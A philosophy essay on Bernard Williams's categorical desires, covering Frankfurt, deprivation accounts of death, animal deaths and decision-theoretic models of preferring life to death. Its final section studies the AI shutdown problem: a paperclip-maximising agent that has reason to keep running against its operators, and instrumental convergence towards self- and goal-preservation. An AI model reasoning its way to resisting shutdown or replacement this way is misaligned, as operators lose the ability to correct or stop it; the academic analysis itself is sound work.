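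This is plausible when someone is seriously asking whether to go on. Suppose a man who has lost his wife and children in a flood asks a friend why he should carry on living. Telling him that he wants to won't help much. He may already know that part of him wants to live, and be asking whether to act on that desire. The friend would do better to mention the man's brother, who needs him, or the orchard he planted last year. But most people never ask this question, and what would help this man may not be what gives everyone else a reason to live.

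### Frankfurt's reversal

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Harry Frankfurt (2005) argues that Williams has it backwards. He thinks Williams's account fits only seriously depressed people, who need a special push to get from one day to the next, while everyone else carries on as a matter of course.

Frankfurt expects everyone to accept that, except perhaps in very unusual circumstances, the fact that an action would protect someone's life is a reason for that person to do it, though there may be stronger reasons against it. When we hear that a woman fought off an attacker, we agree that she had a reason to fight without asking what projects she had. According to Frankfurt, people look for worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would prefer not to be bored, rather than going on living because they have projects.

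Frankfurt thinks we intend to go on living because we love living, presumably as a result of natural selection. He doesn't mean that we especially enjoy it, since many people put up with a great deal of suffering just to stay alive. He thinks even people who want to die because they are miserable love living. They hate the misery and would end it and keep their lives if they could. Nobody arrives at this love by weighing reasons to live, because those reasons come from the love. Similarly, he thinks parents generally find their children valuable because they love them, not the other way around.

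If Frankfurt is right, it is harder to find out whether someone's desires are conditional on living. One test was whether the 92-year-old widower would want to live if his tiredness and loneliness disappeared. But suppose he also loves living, and give this a value of +5. He would then want to live without those burdens whether or not his other desires counted in favor of living, so the test would not show whether his desire for breakfast is conditional.

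None of this counts against Williams's distinction, because the desire to go on living, as Frankfurt describes it, has all three marks of a categorical desire. Frankfurt and Williams disagree about whether this desire depends on other desires.

Even here, Williams and Frankfurt agree about more than Frankfurt suggests. Williams accepts that people have a strong drive to stay alive, and denies only that citing it can answer someone who asks why he should. Frankfurt writes that people demand reasons for preserving their lives only when their urge to preserve them has become drastically weaker. But an urge that weak will hardly supply the reasons they demand, so on either account the man who lost his family needs to hear about his brother.

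Frankfurt's theory of reasons helps to explain this. In the first of the two lectures, he denies that wanting something automatically gives someone a reason to pursue it. He imagines having a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill the son he loves. He says he would have no reason to act on it, not even a weak reason that stronger ones override, because he would not identify with the desire. Identifying with a desire is usually effortless, and may involve no more than being willing to have it and to let it influence one. Most of us accept our desire to live in this way without noticing it, but the man who lost his family has noticed his desire to live and hasn't decided whether to accept it.

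Frankfurt is less convincing about where projects come from. Someone who takes up bridge in retirement may well do it to fill the time. But a mother doesn't care for her child because she expects to live another forty years and wants something to do. Frankfurt can hardly think she does, since he defines love as concern for someone or something for its own sake. If she fights her way through an illness because her child needs her, her reason to live comes from loving the child, and she could have it even if she had stopped loving life. Frankfurt may have found a reason to live that Williams neglected, but he hasn't shown that the reasons Williams describes depend on it.

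### Desires that a person disowns

A person might disown a categorical desire too. A gambler may want to stay alive so that he can win back what he has lost, and this desire may get him through a serious illness, even though he despises it and wishes he could be rid of it. Mitchell-Yellin argues that because people can be alienated from their desires in this way, desires can't give them reasons to live in the way Williams supposed. His argument, which relies on work by the philosopher Gary Watson, runs roughly as follows:

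1. A person can have a desire without identifying with it, and then it doesn't give him a reason to live.
2. We might say that he identifies with the desire if he has a further desire, such as the desire to be moved by the first one.
3. But he may not identify with the further desire either. We then have to add a third desire, and so on for ever, or stop at some point without being able to say why we stopped there.
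4. So if a person identifies with a desire, this must be because of something other than a desire.
5. The best candidate is that he values what he desires.

Mitchell-Yellin thinks Williams's own example of Elina Makropulos commits him to the first step. If her boredom means that she has lost all her categorical desires, then the bored woman would not be Elina, because Mitchell-Yellin takes Williams to hold that a person stays the same person only by keeping some of them. If she still has them but they no longer grip her, then she is alienated from them, and Williams has to accept that such alienation is possible.

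Gorman instead interprets Elina's boredom as an emotional reaction to having no categorical desires left. Having none isn't the same as being bored. Gorman imagines an Eternally Sleeping Beauty who has never formed any categorical desires, and it would be odd to call her bored. On this interpretation Elina isn't alienated from anything, though Williams would have to explain what makes her the same person, perhaps by appealing to her body or memories. But this interpretation doesn't answer Mitchell-Yellin's argument, because the gambler example is enough to support its first step.

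Mitchell-Yellin takes valuing something to mean having several connected dispositions. A man who values his watch tends to think it is good, to be glad when it is safe and upset when someone scratches it, to think he has reasons to care about it, and to want to protect it. This account seems to distinguish the gambler from someone who is staying alive to finish a book. The gambler is strongly motivated, but he doesn't think winning back the money is good or that he has any reason to care about it.

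Mitchell-Yellin also cites psychological experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols. They asked people to imagine meeting an acquaintance for the first time in forty years. Participants were most likely to judge that he was a different person if his moral traits had changed, for example if he could no longer tell right from wrong. Changes in his memory, personality or preferences mattered less. People were also more likely to see a dementia patient as essentially different if the disease mainly affected moral traits than if it mainly affected memory.

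This is weak evidence that values give people reasons to live. Mitchell-Yellin admits that it isn't clear how the moral traits in these experiments correspond to what he calls values. A person can value a watch or a garden, and these aren't moral traits. Nichols also told him that the researchers now think the judgments are about what someone is like, which may change without the person literally becoming someone else. As Mitchell-Yellin describes the experiments, nobody asked the participants what would give a person a reason to keep living.

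Frankfurt's account of identification suggests a way to accept the fourth step of the argument and resist the fifth. Identifying with a desire may just mean being willing to have it, in which case it requires neither a further desire nor valuing anything. The woman who wants to live long enough to see how a serial novel ends may think the novel is trash. But she doesn't mind wanting to know the ending, and on a bad evening that desire could be a reason to live through the week.

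### Do values need the distinction too?

Values do seem more helpful than desires in explaining why people who have got most of what they wanted often still have plenty of reasons to live. Mitchell-Yellin points out that a man can sensibly go on valuing a watch after he has bought it, when it no longer makes sense for him to want to have it. Similarly, a writer's desire to finish her book gives her a reason to live only until she finishes it. If she values the book, she may afterwards want to defend it against critics or see a good translation published.

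However, values don't always give a person a reason to live. Mitchell-Yellin distinguishes wanting to protect something oneself from wanting it to be protected, which need not involve oneself. He imagines putting his watch in a safe deposit box and learning from a trustworthy oracle that it will be safe forever. He still values the watch, but he no longer needs to be alive for its sake. The same is true of a father who learns that his daughter will do equally well without him.

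Mitchell-Yellin thinks that the emotional side of valuing usually gives a person a further reason to live, because one has to exist to feel anything about what happens to the watch. This doesn't seem to follow. A man who tends to feel relieved when his watch is safe doesn't thereby have a reason to stay alive to feel that relief, any more than someone who tends to sneeze near cats has a reason to find a cat.

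Suppose two brothers each inherit a watch from their father. Each thinks his watch is good, worries about it, sees reasons to look after it, and wants to keep it working. One hopes to live longer partly so he can keep looking after his. The other will gladly look after his for as long as he lives, and has left it to a nephew who will take equally good care of it. Both brothers value their watches by Mitchell-Yellin's definition, but only the first brother's watch gives him a reason to live. We need something like Williams's distinction to describe this difference. Mitchell-Yellin's argument therefore counts against the claim that categorical desires give reasons simply because people have them, but not against the distinction itself.

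### Valuing human existence

Rosati, who criticised the way Williams classified desires, also explains differently why continued life attracts us. According to Mitchell-Yellin, she draws on Kant to argue that our valuing human existence is a source of reasons that doesn't depend on desire. Kant thought every person deserves respect as a rational agent, whatever they want. If human existence has this kind of importance, someone who has lost interest in everything may still have a reason to go on living.

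Frankfurt rejects this sort of explanation. He grants that many people claim to believe every human life is intrinsically valuable, but he doesn't think this is the main reason they are determined to go on living. He also denies that anything is important in itself, apart from what people care about. Rosati could answer that she is explaining what reasons people have, and that people often have reasons they don't act on.

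Williams would have a more serious objection, based on his general theory of reasons. *The Predicament of Temporality* (Bagnoli 2025) describes Williams's settled position as the view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her from her existing motives to doing it. Suppose Elina Makropulos is told that human existence is valuable and is unmoved. If no sound deliberation from her existing motives would lead her to want to go on living, Williams would deny that she has a reason to.

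Suppose instead that she does value human existence, and that this could move her. Then she has an attitude that doesn't assume she will be alive and that gives her a reason to live. It may not be a desire, but it is otherwise just like a categorical desire. It might also give her less reason to live than Rosati wants. Someone who values human existence in general has as much reason to save a stranger's life as her own, and she would seem to have more reason to save two strangers than to save herself.

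Williams's theory of reasons also helps him answer Mitchell-Yellin. Bagnoli says that, for Williams, a person's practical reasons can rest on interests, concerns, beliefs and outlooks as well as desires. If they can also rest on values, Williams could accept that values give people reasons to live without changing much else in his theory. He can also explain how the friend's reminder about the orchard might help. The man who lost his family may feel no wish to see the trees grow. But if thinking clearly about what he already cares about would lead him to want this, he has a reason to live that he hasn't yet noticed.

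Rosati's explanation still has an advantage for anyone who finds it hard to believe that a person could run out of reasons to live. Williams allows for this, because categorical desires are unconditional but not permanent. Bagnoli sees the same contrast in Williams's wider dispute with Kant. Kant thinks reason unifies a person's life over time, while Williams thinks people value their lives because of desires that arise and decline.

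### What death takes away

On the deprivation account, death is bad for the person who dies if she would have had a better life by not dying when she did. We work out how bad it is by comparing the life she had with the life she would otherwise have had. Suppose we could measure the goods and evils in a life on a single scale. A writer dies at fifty in a car crash, after a life worth 50. If she had escaped the crash, she would have lived to eighty and had a life worth 75, so her death was bad for her to the extent of 25. If those extra thirty years would instead have been so painful that they reduced the total to 40, her death was good for her to the extent of 10.

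In *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, the philosopher Travis Timmerman contrasts the deprivation account with categorical desire views, on which death is bad because, and to the extent that, it thwarts the person's categorical desires. Timmerman notes that nearly all philosophers who think death can be bad for the person who dies accept some form of the deprivation account.

The two accounts often agree. If the writer had lived, finishing her book would probably have been good for her, so her death both deprived her of something good and thwarted a categorical desire. The accounts disagree about the woman who looks forward to breakfast but doesn't care whether she wakes up for it. Suppose she dies painlessly in the night and would otherwise have had twenty pleasant years. On the deprivation account, her death was very bad for her because she lost those years. On a categorical desire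 view, it wasn't bad for her at all, because she had no categorical desires for it to thwart.

Both verdicts have some appeal, since she missed a great deal but wouldn't have minded missing it. Her case doesn't settle much, so Timmerman looks for cases in which categorical desire views have implications that are harder to accept.

### Failing to revive someone

Timmerman's first objection is that categorical desire views imply that, when someone has died a bad death, it isn't bad for her if nobody resuscitates her. For example, a woman of thirty drowns with a great deal still to do. A doctor could revive her within the hour, and she would have fifty more good years, but he goes to lunch instead. His neglect seems terrible for her, and the deprivation account can explain why: it deprives her of those years. But if only the thwarting of categorical desires is bad, her drowning seems to have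 done all the damage already. She is dead when the doctor leaves for lunch, so she has no desires for him to thwart.

Timmerman considers and rejects various replies to his objections. An obvious one is that people can frustrate a desire after the person who had it has died, as Ted did when he flushed Alice's ashes down the toilet. The drowned woman may still get what she wanted while the doctor can revive her, but he ends that chance by going to lunch. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw holds a version of the categorical desire view that seems to allow this reply. As Bower and Fischer quote him, he thinks death can be bad for someone when it cuts off a good life that she wants now "or wanted earlier, to live".

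This reply works for the woman who drowned, but only because of what she wanted before she drowned. Suppose a girl drowns on Thursday, and her one categorical desire was to sing in a concert on Friday. On Saturday, too late for the concert, a doctor finds a way to revive her and give her seventy good years. Reviving her would satisfy none of the desires she had, so on this view leaving her dead isn't bad for her. A real girl would have wanted many other things, so the view would rarely give this answer. But it still seems wrong that the loss of seventy good years should matter only if she happened to want something else.

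A defender of Williams could count the desires the girl would have formed if the doctor had revived her. She might have wanted to become a vet and succeeded. But if death is bad because it prevents a person from acquiring and satisfying new desires, it is bad because it deprives her of a better future. This is the deprivation account, with satisfied desires as the goods she loses.

### Preventing a bad existence

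Timmerman also objects that categorical desire views can't explain why it is sometimes good to prevent someone from coming into existence or from continuing to exist. Suppose a couple learn that any child they conceive this month will have a disease that causes severe pain and kills within weeks. If they wait, they prevent an existence of almost nothing but suffering, which most people would say is good. The child's categorical desires can't explain why it is good, since a child who doesn't exist has no desires, and this child would probably not live long enough to form any categorical ones.

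Now suppose that the couple didn't know about the disease and the baby has been born. Many people would think it good for her to die soon. The deprivation account supports this judgment, because the rest of her life would be worse than nothing. But if she has no categorical desires, a categorical desire view implies only that her death isn't bad for her.

One might appeal to negative categorical desires, such as the unconditional desire to be out of pain. If the baby wants the pain to stop, whether by dying or in some other way, her death satisfies this desire. But suppose the doctors have given her a drug that stops the pain until tomorrow. She doesn't want anything to stop at the moment, yet it still seems good for her not to wake up to several more weeks of agony. This reply also doesn't cover the child whom the couple never conceive.

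A defender could answer instead that categorical desires explain only why death is bad, and that we need a different theory to explain when it is good. This is consistent but odd. The baby's agony tomorrow would make it good for her to die tonight, even though she has no desires about tomorrow, but if she were going to be happy tomorrow, that happiness would not make it bad for her to die tonight. The defender needs to explain why future suffering counts when future happiness doesn't.

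The deprivation account may have its own difficulty with the child whom the couple never conceive. It compares a longer life with a shorter one, and here there is only one life to consider. If the couple wait, nobody will exist for whom waiting was better. But the account's supporters can at least say that the child's life would have been bad, without mentioning what the child would have wanted.

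These objections are to categorical desire views, and one can state them without doubting Williams's distinction. They may not even apply to everything Williams says about death. In the passage Gorman quotes, Williams says that "one answer" to why death is an evil is that it prevents us from getting what we want. On a modest reading, this means that a person's death is a misfortune for him if it thwarts his categorical desires, but it might also be a misfortune for other reasons. This claim is compatible with the doctor's neglect being bad for the girl, and it is enough to answer Lucretius, who thought that death is never bad for anyone.

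But Gorman takes Williams to mean that a person has reason to regard death as a misfortune only because of categorical desires. Williams needs this stronger claim when he argues that death stops being a misfortune once those desires are gone. If Elina Makropulos could have had another hundred pleasant years, the deprivation account implies that her death was bad for her, whether or not she wanted to go on living. Timmerman's objections make the stronger claim hard to believe.

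### The deaths of animals

Many people think it isn't wrong to kill an animal painlessly as long as it has had a good life. Bower and Fischer describe one way to defend this view. If death isn't bad for animals, then killing them painlessly doesn't harm them, and it's hard to see why doing so would be wrong in itself. Belshaw defends this position by arguing that animals lack categorical desires.

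Belshaw allows that animals may have simple desires about the future. A dog may want its master to come home and take it for a walk. But he thinks animals have no developed idea of time or of themselves as lasting through it, so they can't derive reasons to go on living from such desires. He concludes that their deaths aren't bad for them "in the way that matters". Bower and Fischer explain that he uses this phrase to allow that death might be bad for a plant in some sense, but not one that gives anybody a reason to save the plant for its own sake.

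Ben Bradley replied in "Is Death Bad for a Cow?" (2016). One of his objections is that Belshaw's theory has the same consequence for human babies, who don't yet want anything that gives them a reason to live. Belshaw accepts that a baby's death isn't bad for it in the way that matters, even if the baby would have had a good life and would later have wanted very much to continue it. Bower and Fischer conclude that it is no use criticising Belshaw for consequences he accepts.

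This may be true if the aim is to change Belshaw's mind. But other people deciding what to believe may reasonably be more confident that a newborn's death is bad for the baby than that Belshaw's theory is true. The deprivation account explains why so many people think the death is bad for the baby, since a baby who dies loses nearly a whole life. Belshaw can point to the parents' grief, but people who donate to children's hospitals usually think they are doing it for the children too.

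Bradley and McDaniel (2013) object more generally that no version of the distinction explains the evil of death. Unlike the case of the babies, their objection concerns the distinction itself, because it implies that Williams's three marks don't pick out one kind of desire that can serve all his purposes.

The dog that wants a walk is an example of how a desire can have some of the marks of a categorical desire without the others. Suppose the dog dies while waiting by the door for its master to come home. Its desire wasn't conditional on being alive, at least if having such a condition requires some idea of one's own life and death. Its death also prevented it from getting the walk. If death can be bad because it stops someone from getting what they want, as Williams says in his reply to Lucretius, then this death seems bad for the dog in a small way. But the desire couldn't help the dog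 decide whether to live, because dogs don't ask that question, and Belshaw denies that it gave the dog a reason to live.

Frankfurt would probably agree with Belshaw that the dog has no reason to live. He says that an insect that dodges when he tries to swat it behaves intelligently without deliberating or reasoning. He thinks that animals, unlike people, can't step back from their impulses and accept or reject them. But things can still be bad for animals. A burn from a hot stove is bad for a dog even if the dog can't treat pain as a reason to avoid the stove. Belshaw needs an argument that death, unlike pain, can be bad for an animal only if the animal can see a reason to live.

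Bower and Fischer look for an argument that Belshaw can't set aside so easily. In one of Bradley's examples, he treats a cow's desire as a desire about its own future. They think he doesn't explain why we should describe it this way, and suggest an explanation based on theories of what mental states are about. According to one such theory, teleosemantics, what a state is about depends on its biological function. For example, a thirsty cow's desire makes it walk to the trough, and the function of the desire is to get the cow to drink. Since desires serve to bring about things that haven't happened yet, it is natural to suppose that they are about the future. Bower and Fischer add that readers who distrust talk of biological functions could use other theories, such as the pragmatist view that we learn what a thought means by asking what conduct it tends to produce.

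This may be a good account of what cows want, but it doesn't yet show that their desires are categorical. The wish for a painless old age is also about the future, yet it is conditional in Williams's sense. Belshaw has already admitted that animals may have simple desires about the future, so he could accept everything Bower and Fischer say about the trough and still deny that it gives the cow a reason to live.

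Bower and Fischer answer partly by appealing to caution. If we aren't sure whether animals have categorical desires, it may be safer to assume that they do. They recognise that this could go too far, because if we attributed categorical desires to insects, we would probably have to change our ideas about how to act quite radically. They hope that reasonable caution can be separated from excessive caution. They conclude that death can be bad for animals, but that no particular rule about how to treat animals follows from this.

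On the deprivation account, a farmer could reach the same conclusion without knowing exactly what his cows want. He would only have to ask whether a cow he is about to kill would otherwise have had more good days than bad. If so, death is bad for the cow, even if it has never wanted anything beyond its next drink.

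## Can the distinction be read off an agent's preferences?

If some of a person's desires are conditional on her being alive and others are categorical, one might expect the difference to show in her preferences. A thirsty cow can't tell us whether it wants water only on the assumption that it will be alive, but we can watch what it chooses. Decision theorists describe people in much the same way, by how they rank outcomes and gambles. A person prefers the outcome she ranks higher and is indifferent between outcomes she ranks equally. If her ranking is orderly enough, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher probability-weighted average utility.

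### Measuring a conditional desire

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), Richard Bradley (not Ben Bradley, McDaniel's co-author) uses life insurance to illustrate conditional preference. A man would rather receive a payment while he is alive than have the insurer pay it when he is dead. But on the assumption that he is dead, he may be indifferent between the two. Leonard Savage's classic theory requires people to rank consequences the same way whatever state the world is in, but Bradley doesn't think rationality demands this.

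Bradley also measures how strong a conditional desire is. Let *A* be the proposition that a woman called Ada is alive on Saturday, let *F* be the proposition that she is free of pain then, and let *V* measure how desirable she finds a proposition. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, defines the desirability of *F* conditional on *A*, on a scale that gives logical truths the value 0, as:

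*V*(*F* | *A*) = *V*(*A* and *F*) − *V*(*A*)

Here *V*(*A*) is the average value of the ways Ada might be alive, weighted by how likely each is if she lives. Suppose she assigns 15 to being alive without pain and 5 to being alive in pain, and thinks the two equally likely. Then *V*(*A*) is 10, and *V*(*F* | *A*) is 15 − 10 = 5. The subtraction removes the value she places on being alive and leaves only the difference that freedom from pain makes. Replacing *F* with *A* gives 0, so on the assumption that she is alive, being alive is worth nothing extra to her.

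This suits Williams well, because a desire measured in this way does not bear on whether to live. In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Bradley also thinks that a person's conditional attitudes are components of her present attitudes, and that she forms them by considering the possibility that the condition is true. They are not the attitudes she is disposed to acquire on learning that it is true. So a woman who does back exercises at forty for the sake of a painless old age already has the conditional desire that explains them.

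The decision theorist James Joyce thinks we need a different measure to make sense of choice. As Bradley reports in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (2022), Joyce uses an absolute measure, on which the desirability of *F* supposing *A* is the desirability of *A* and *F* both holding. For Ada this is 15, not 5. Joyce's example is a choice between birding and surfing when a friend may bring either binoculars or a wetsuit. He thinks we have to compare how good it would be for the friend to bring binoculars if we go birding with how good that would be if we go surfing. Bradley replies that we need only compare, from our present point of view, the situations we expect to result from birding and from surfing.

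They agree about when to choose birding, so their dispute is partly about what to call the quantities someone compares when she asks whether to live. On either view, she has to compare dying with living and everything she expects her life to contain. Bradley's conditional desirabilities don't give her that comparison. Suppose comfort on Saturday makes a difference of 5 to Ada if she is alive, and having her ashes scattered on a mountain makes a difference of 3 if she is dead. Bradley allows us to compare these numbers, but the fact that 5 is more than 3 doesn't imply that Ada would rather be alive.

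### Three people who rank lives alike

A made-up model shows how much conditional preferences leave undetermined. Let death have utility 0, and let a life with feature *x* have utility *v*(*x*) + *k*. The value *v*(*x*) is 10 if the feature is freedom from pain and 0 if it is pain, and *k* is whatever else living is worth to the person compared with dying. Ada's *k* is 5, Bert's is −5, and Cleo's is −20.

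| | *k* | Life without pain | Life with pain | Death | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | Either life to death |
| Bert | −5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | A painless life to death, and death to a painful life |
| Cleo | −20 | −10 | −20 | 0 | Death to either life |

All three value a painless life 10 more than a painful one. If each thinks pain is as likely as not, *V*(*F* | *A*) is 5 for all of them. But Ada would rather live even in pain, and Cleo would rather die even without it. The three could still agree about every pair of lives however many other features we added, such as hot dinners and football matches. Adding the same *k* to the value of every life never changes their order, so we can't tell from someone's preferences conditional on living whether they want to live.

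Joyce's measure distinguishes the three only because it includes *k*. It gives freedom from pain a score of 15 for Ada, 5 for Bert and −10 for Cleo, but Cleo's −10 doesn't mean that she dislikes being free of pain.

Bradley's theory also gives a value to the prospect that one will be free of pain if one lives. This value is *V*(*F* | *A*) multiplied by the probability of living, so if each of the three has an even chance of living, it is 2.5 for all of them. The material conditional, by contrast, is true if one is either dead or free of pain. Learning that it was true would raise the probability of death from one-half to two-thirds, which Cleo would welcome and Ada would not. Bradley's version leaves the probability of death unchanged, and seems closer to what people mean when they say they want to be comfortable if they live.

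A choice can reveal *k* if it changes the agent's chance of surviving. Suppose wearing a bicycle helmet reduces the risk of death from 2% to 1%. Living is worth 10 to Ada on average, since pain is as likely as not, so the helmet is worth 0.1 to her. Living is worth −15 to Cleo on average, so the helmet is worth −0.15 to her and she would rather not wear it. Buying life insurance doesn't reveal *k*, as long as it has no effect on how long the buyer lives. If Ada has a 99% chance of surviving the year whichever policy she buys, adding *k* to every outcome in which she survives adds 0.99*k* to the value of every policy, so she will choose the same one as before.

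Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, discuss life insurance and safety as applications of a theory in which an outcome's value may depend on the state of the world. They suggest turning to hypothetical preferences when people's choices only partially identify their probabilities and utilities. We might ask Cleo whether she would take a pill that was certain to kill her painlessly. We would learn from her answer how she ranks living and dying, but not which of her desires was responsible for that ranking.

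### Two explanations of the same ranking

Bert's ranking of these outcomes is complete. He gives 5 to a painless life, 0 to death and −5 to a painful life. But there are at least two ways to divide these totals among his attitudes to being alive, to freedom from pain and to pain.

| | Being alive | Freedom from pain | Pain | Total for a painless life | Total for a painful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
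| Bert finds being alive a burden | −5 | +10 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Bert is glad to be alive | +5 | 0 | −10 | 5 | −5 |

If Bert finds being alive a burden, his desire for freedom from pain gives him a reason to live, because it makes the burden worth bearing. If he is glad to be alive, freedom from pain adds nothing, and his aversion to pain can only give him a reason to die. The totals are the same in both cases, so he will make the same choices between these outcomes and between gambles on them. There are infinitely many ways to divide the totals, because we can give being alive any value *c* as long as we give freedom from pain 5 − *c* and pain −5 − *c*.

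So even a full list of Bert's choices between living and dying would not settle the dilemma about pain, because it would not show whether the wish to be free of pain is a conditional desire or an unconditional aversion.

Bert's preference about being kept alive while permanently unconscious separates the two explanations only if we already know which features matter to him and can assume that each adds the same amount to every life. Suppose freedom from pain means a comfort that Bert has to feel. If he were permanently unconscious, he would have neither comfort nor pain, and only being alive would count. He would then want the hospital to turn off his ventilator if he finds being alive a burden, and to leave it on if he is glad to be alive. But he may be glad to be alive and still give −10 to being unconscious, in which case he would also want it turned off.

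The plus and minus signs are also less informative than they look, because they depend on where we put zero. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), which Bradley wrote with H. Orri Stefánsson, discusses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. A logical truth is no news, so its desirability is 0. Someone almost certain to survive the day would not be very excited to learn that she will, but would be devastated to learn that she won't.

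Suppose she is 99.9% sure of surviving and values it 100 units more than dying. On Jeffrey's scale, surviving has a desirability of 0.1 and dying has −99.9. The 0.1 doesn't mean she hardly wants to live, since she may be like Williams's happy person, who never asks whether to go on. If we move the zero so that dying gets 0, surviving gets 100, and her preferences stay the same.

### Is choice the wrong evidence?

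One could conclude that Williams's distinction applies to whole rankings and not to single desires. Ada prefers living to dying whether or not she will be in pain, Cleo prefers dying either way, and Bert's preference depends on the pain. On this view, there is no further fact about which of Bert's desires gives him a reason to live. Williams might accept part of this, since he thinks a whole nexus of projects usually keeps a person going.

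But he could then no longer say, as he wanted to, that the writer's unfinished book gives her a reason to live and that her wish for a painless old age doesn't. If only whole rankings favor living or dying, we can say that she would rather live, and that she would rather live without pain, but we can't single out the book as her reason.

The alternative is to say that choice is the wrong evidence for desires, or at least not enough. Bradley gives this some support, although he thinks a person should choose whichever available option she most prefers. He regards preferences as a kind of judgement, and he agrees with a critic, Thoma, that attitudes to the properties of things often explain preferences between the things. If he likes sweet fruit and believes the pear in front of him is sweet, this explains why he wants it, though he may still not want it if it is also discoloured. But if a man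 turns down the pear, we can't tell from his refusal whether he dislikes the discolouration or doesn't care for sweetness.

*Decision Theory with a Human Face* raises a related problem for inferring preferences from choices alone. We can see which option a person takes, but not how he conceives of the options or what he believes will follow from them. The natural remedy is to describe the options to him, but Bradley remarks that if we have to talk to people anyway, we might as well ask them what they prefer.

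We could similarly ask Bert how he feels about being alive. He might say that he is tired of it but that his comfortable days make up for it. Or he might say that he is glad every morning to be alive, until his back starts to hurt. Freedom from pain seems to give him a reason to live if he gives the first answer, but not if he gives the second. We also rely on feelings when we ask what the dying patient would be sorry to miss, or whether the thought of dying before the sale would comfort the farmer.

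Bert may be wrong about himself, especially if Frankfurt is right that most people love living without noticing it. But his view of himself is still some evidence, and it seems too quick to conclude that his desires don't differ just because his choices don't reveal the difference. That conclusion is more plausible for an agent that only ranks its options, with no feelings about them and no thoughts about why it ranks them as it does.

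### When lives are not ranked with death

So far Ada, Bert and Cleo have all ranked each life against death. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and incomplete if neither is true for some pair.

The woman who looks forward to breakfast but doesn't care whether she wakes up for it would rather have a morning with breakfast than one without. So she can't be indifferent, in the decision theorist's sense, between death and each of these mornings. If she ranked both mornings equally with death, consistency would require her to rank them equally with each other. If she thinks neither morning is better or worse than dying, her preferences must therefore be incomplete.

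A small improvement to the breakfast can show whether she is exactly indifferent between waking up for it and dying, or doesn't rank the two at all. Suppose someone adds good coffee. If she was indifferent, the coffee should make her prefer to wake up. If she didn't rank the two, she may be pleased about the coffee and still have no preference about waking up. Her desire for the coffee is then conditional on living.

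Bradley doesn't think she is irrational. He says that completeness is clearly not a condition of rationality, and that nobody is required to have an opinion about everything. We can represent incomplete preferences by a set of complete rankings that agree wherever the person has a preference. Hers could be rankings like those of Ada, Bert and Cleo, with breakfast in place of freedom from pain. All of them put the morning with breakfast above the morning without it, but they differ on whether the morning with breakfast is better than death.

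She may still have to choose, for example if a doctor offers her a treatment she will die without. Bradley's book considers two strategies for people with incomplete opinions: making up their minds and applying a different decision rule.

If she makes up her mind, she forms a preference that she didn't have before. She might think about the treatment for a week and come to want to see another summer. Her decision to accept the treatment would be good evidence that she has a categorical desire now, but not that she had one when the doctor first asked.

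A cautious rule might tell her to choose the option whose lowest value across the rankings is highest. With the figures for Ada, Bert and Cleo, the better morning gets 15, 5 and −10, while death gets 0 each time. The lowest value for living is −10, so the rule favors dying. But we could subtract each ranking's *k* from all the figures in that ranking without changing anybody's preferences. The better morning would then get 10 in each ranking, and death would get −5, 5 and 20. Now the lowest value for dying is −5, so the rule favors living. Before using the rule, she would need a reason to prefer one scale to the other, and her preferences don't supply one.

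A more permissive rule lets her choose any option as long as she doesn't prefer another available one. It allows her to accept the treatment or refuse it, so habit, a drive to stay alive or a coin toss may decide. This can go wrong over several choices. Suppose a patient prefers a painless life to a painful one but doesn't rank either against death. In March he refuses a treatment that would give him a painless life, which the rule allows. In April his doctors offer another treatment that would save him but leave him in pain. The rule allows him to accept it, and he ends up with a worse life than the one he turned down.

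He could avoid this by never accepting an option he considers worse than one he has already refused. He would then have to refuse the painful treatment in April and die. But another patient with the same preferences, whose doctors had never offered the painless treatment, could accept the painful one and live. Under this policy, each patient's options in April depend on what his doctors offered him in March as well as on what he wants.

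## Does the distinction sort the preferences of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as booking a flight or repairing software. Its operators may want to switch it off before it has finished, and whether it lets them may depend on what it prefers. Engineers have some control over those preferences. They can try to build an agent like the woman who looks forward to breakfast but doesn't care whether she wakes up for it. For now, we can count an agent as alive while it is running.

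### A goal in the outside world

The usual example is an agent that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. It can't make paperclips once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with many different goals would have such reasons, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) quotes Bostrom's thesis that some means raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Staying in existence is supposed to be one of them.

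The agent's desire for paperclips isn't conditional on its running. It is also existence-independent, since there can be paperclips after the agent is gone, so we can treat it like the father's desire that his daughter do well. Suppose a warehouse has a 90% chance of filling up with paperclips if the agent keeps running and a 30% chance if it stops. If a full warehouse is worth *w*, the desire gives the agent a reason of strength 0.6*w* to keep running. But if the operators plan to replace the agent with a better machine that has a 95% chance of filling the warehouse, the strength is −0.05*w*, and the agent should prefer to be replaced. By contrast, a chess program that wanted to win a tournament itself would have no reason to let a stronger program take its place.

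This calculation assumes that staying on promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that raising its probability is only one candidate.

The better machine must also want paperclips, or at least make them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumentally rational agents would tend to do if someone picked their basic desires at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. But an agent can preserve a desire without preserving itself. The paperclip agent could pass its desire on to a successor.

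In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Whether it does may depend partly on whether the goal is conditional on its own persistence. An agent that wants paperclips only for as long as it wants them has no reason to mind losing the desire. Similarly, a child who wants to be a fireman only if he still wants to be one as an adult needn't guard against losing interest.

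Thorstad objects instead that an agent may have several final goals, some of which may count against staying on. An agent that cares about people's welfare as well as paperclips could have good reason to stop if its work was about to hurt someone. So even if staying on would serve one of an agent's goals, we can't infer that the agent will avoid shutdown.

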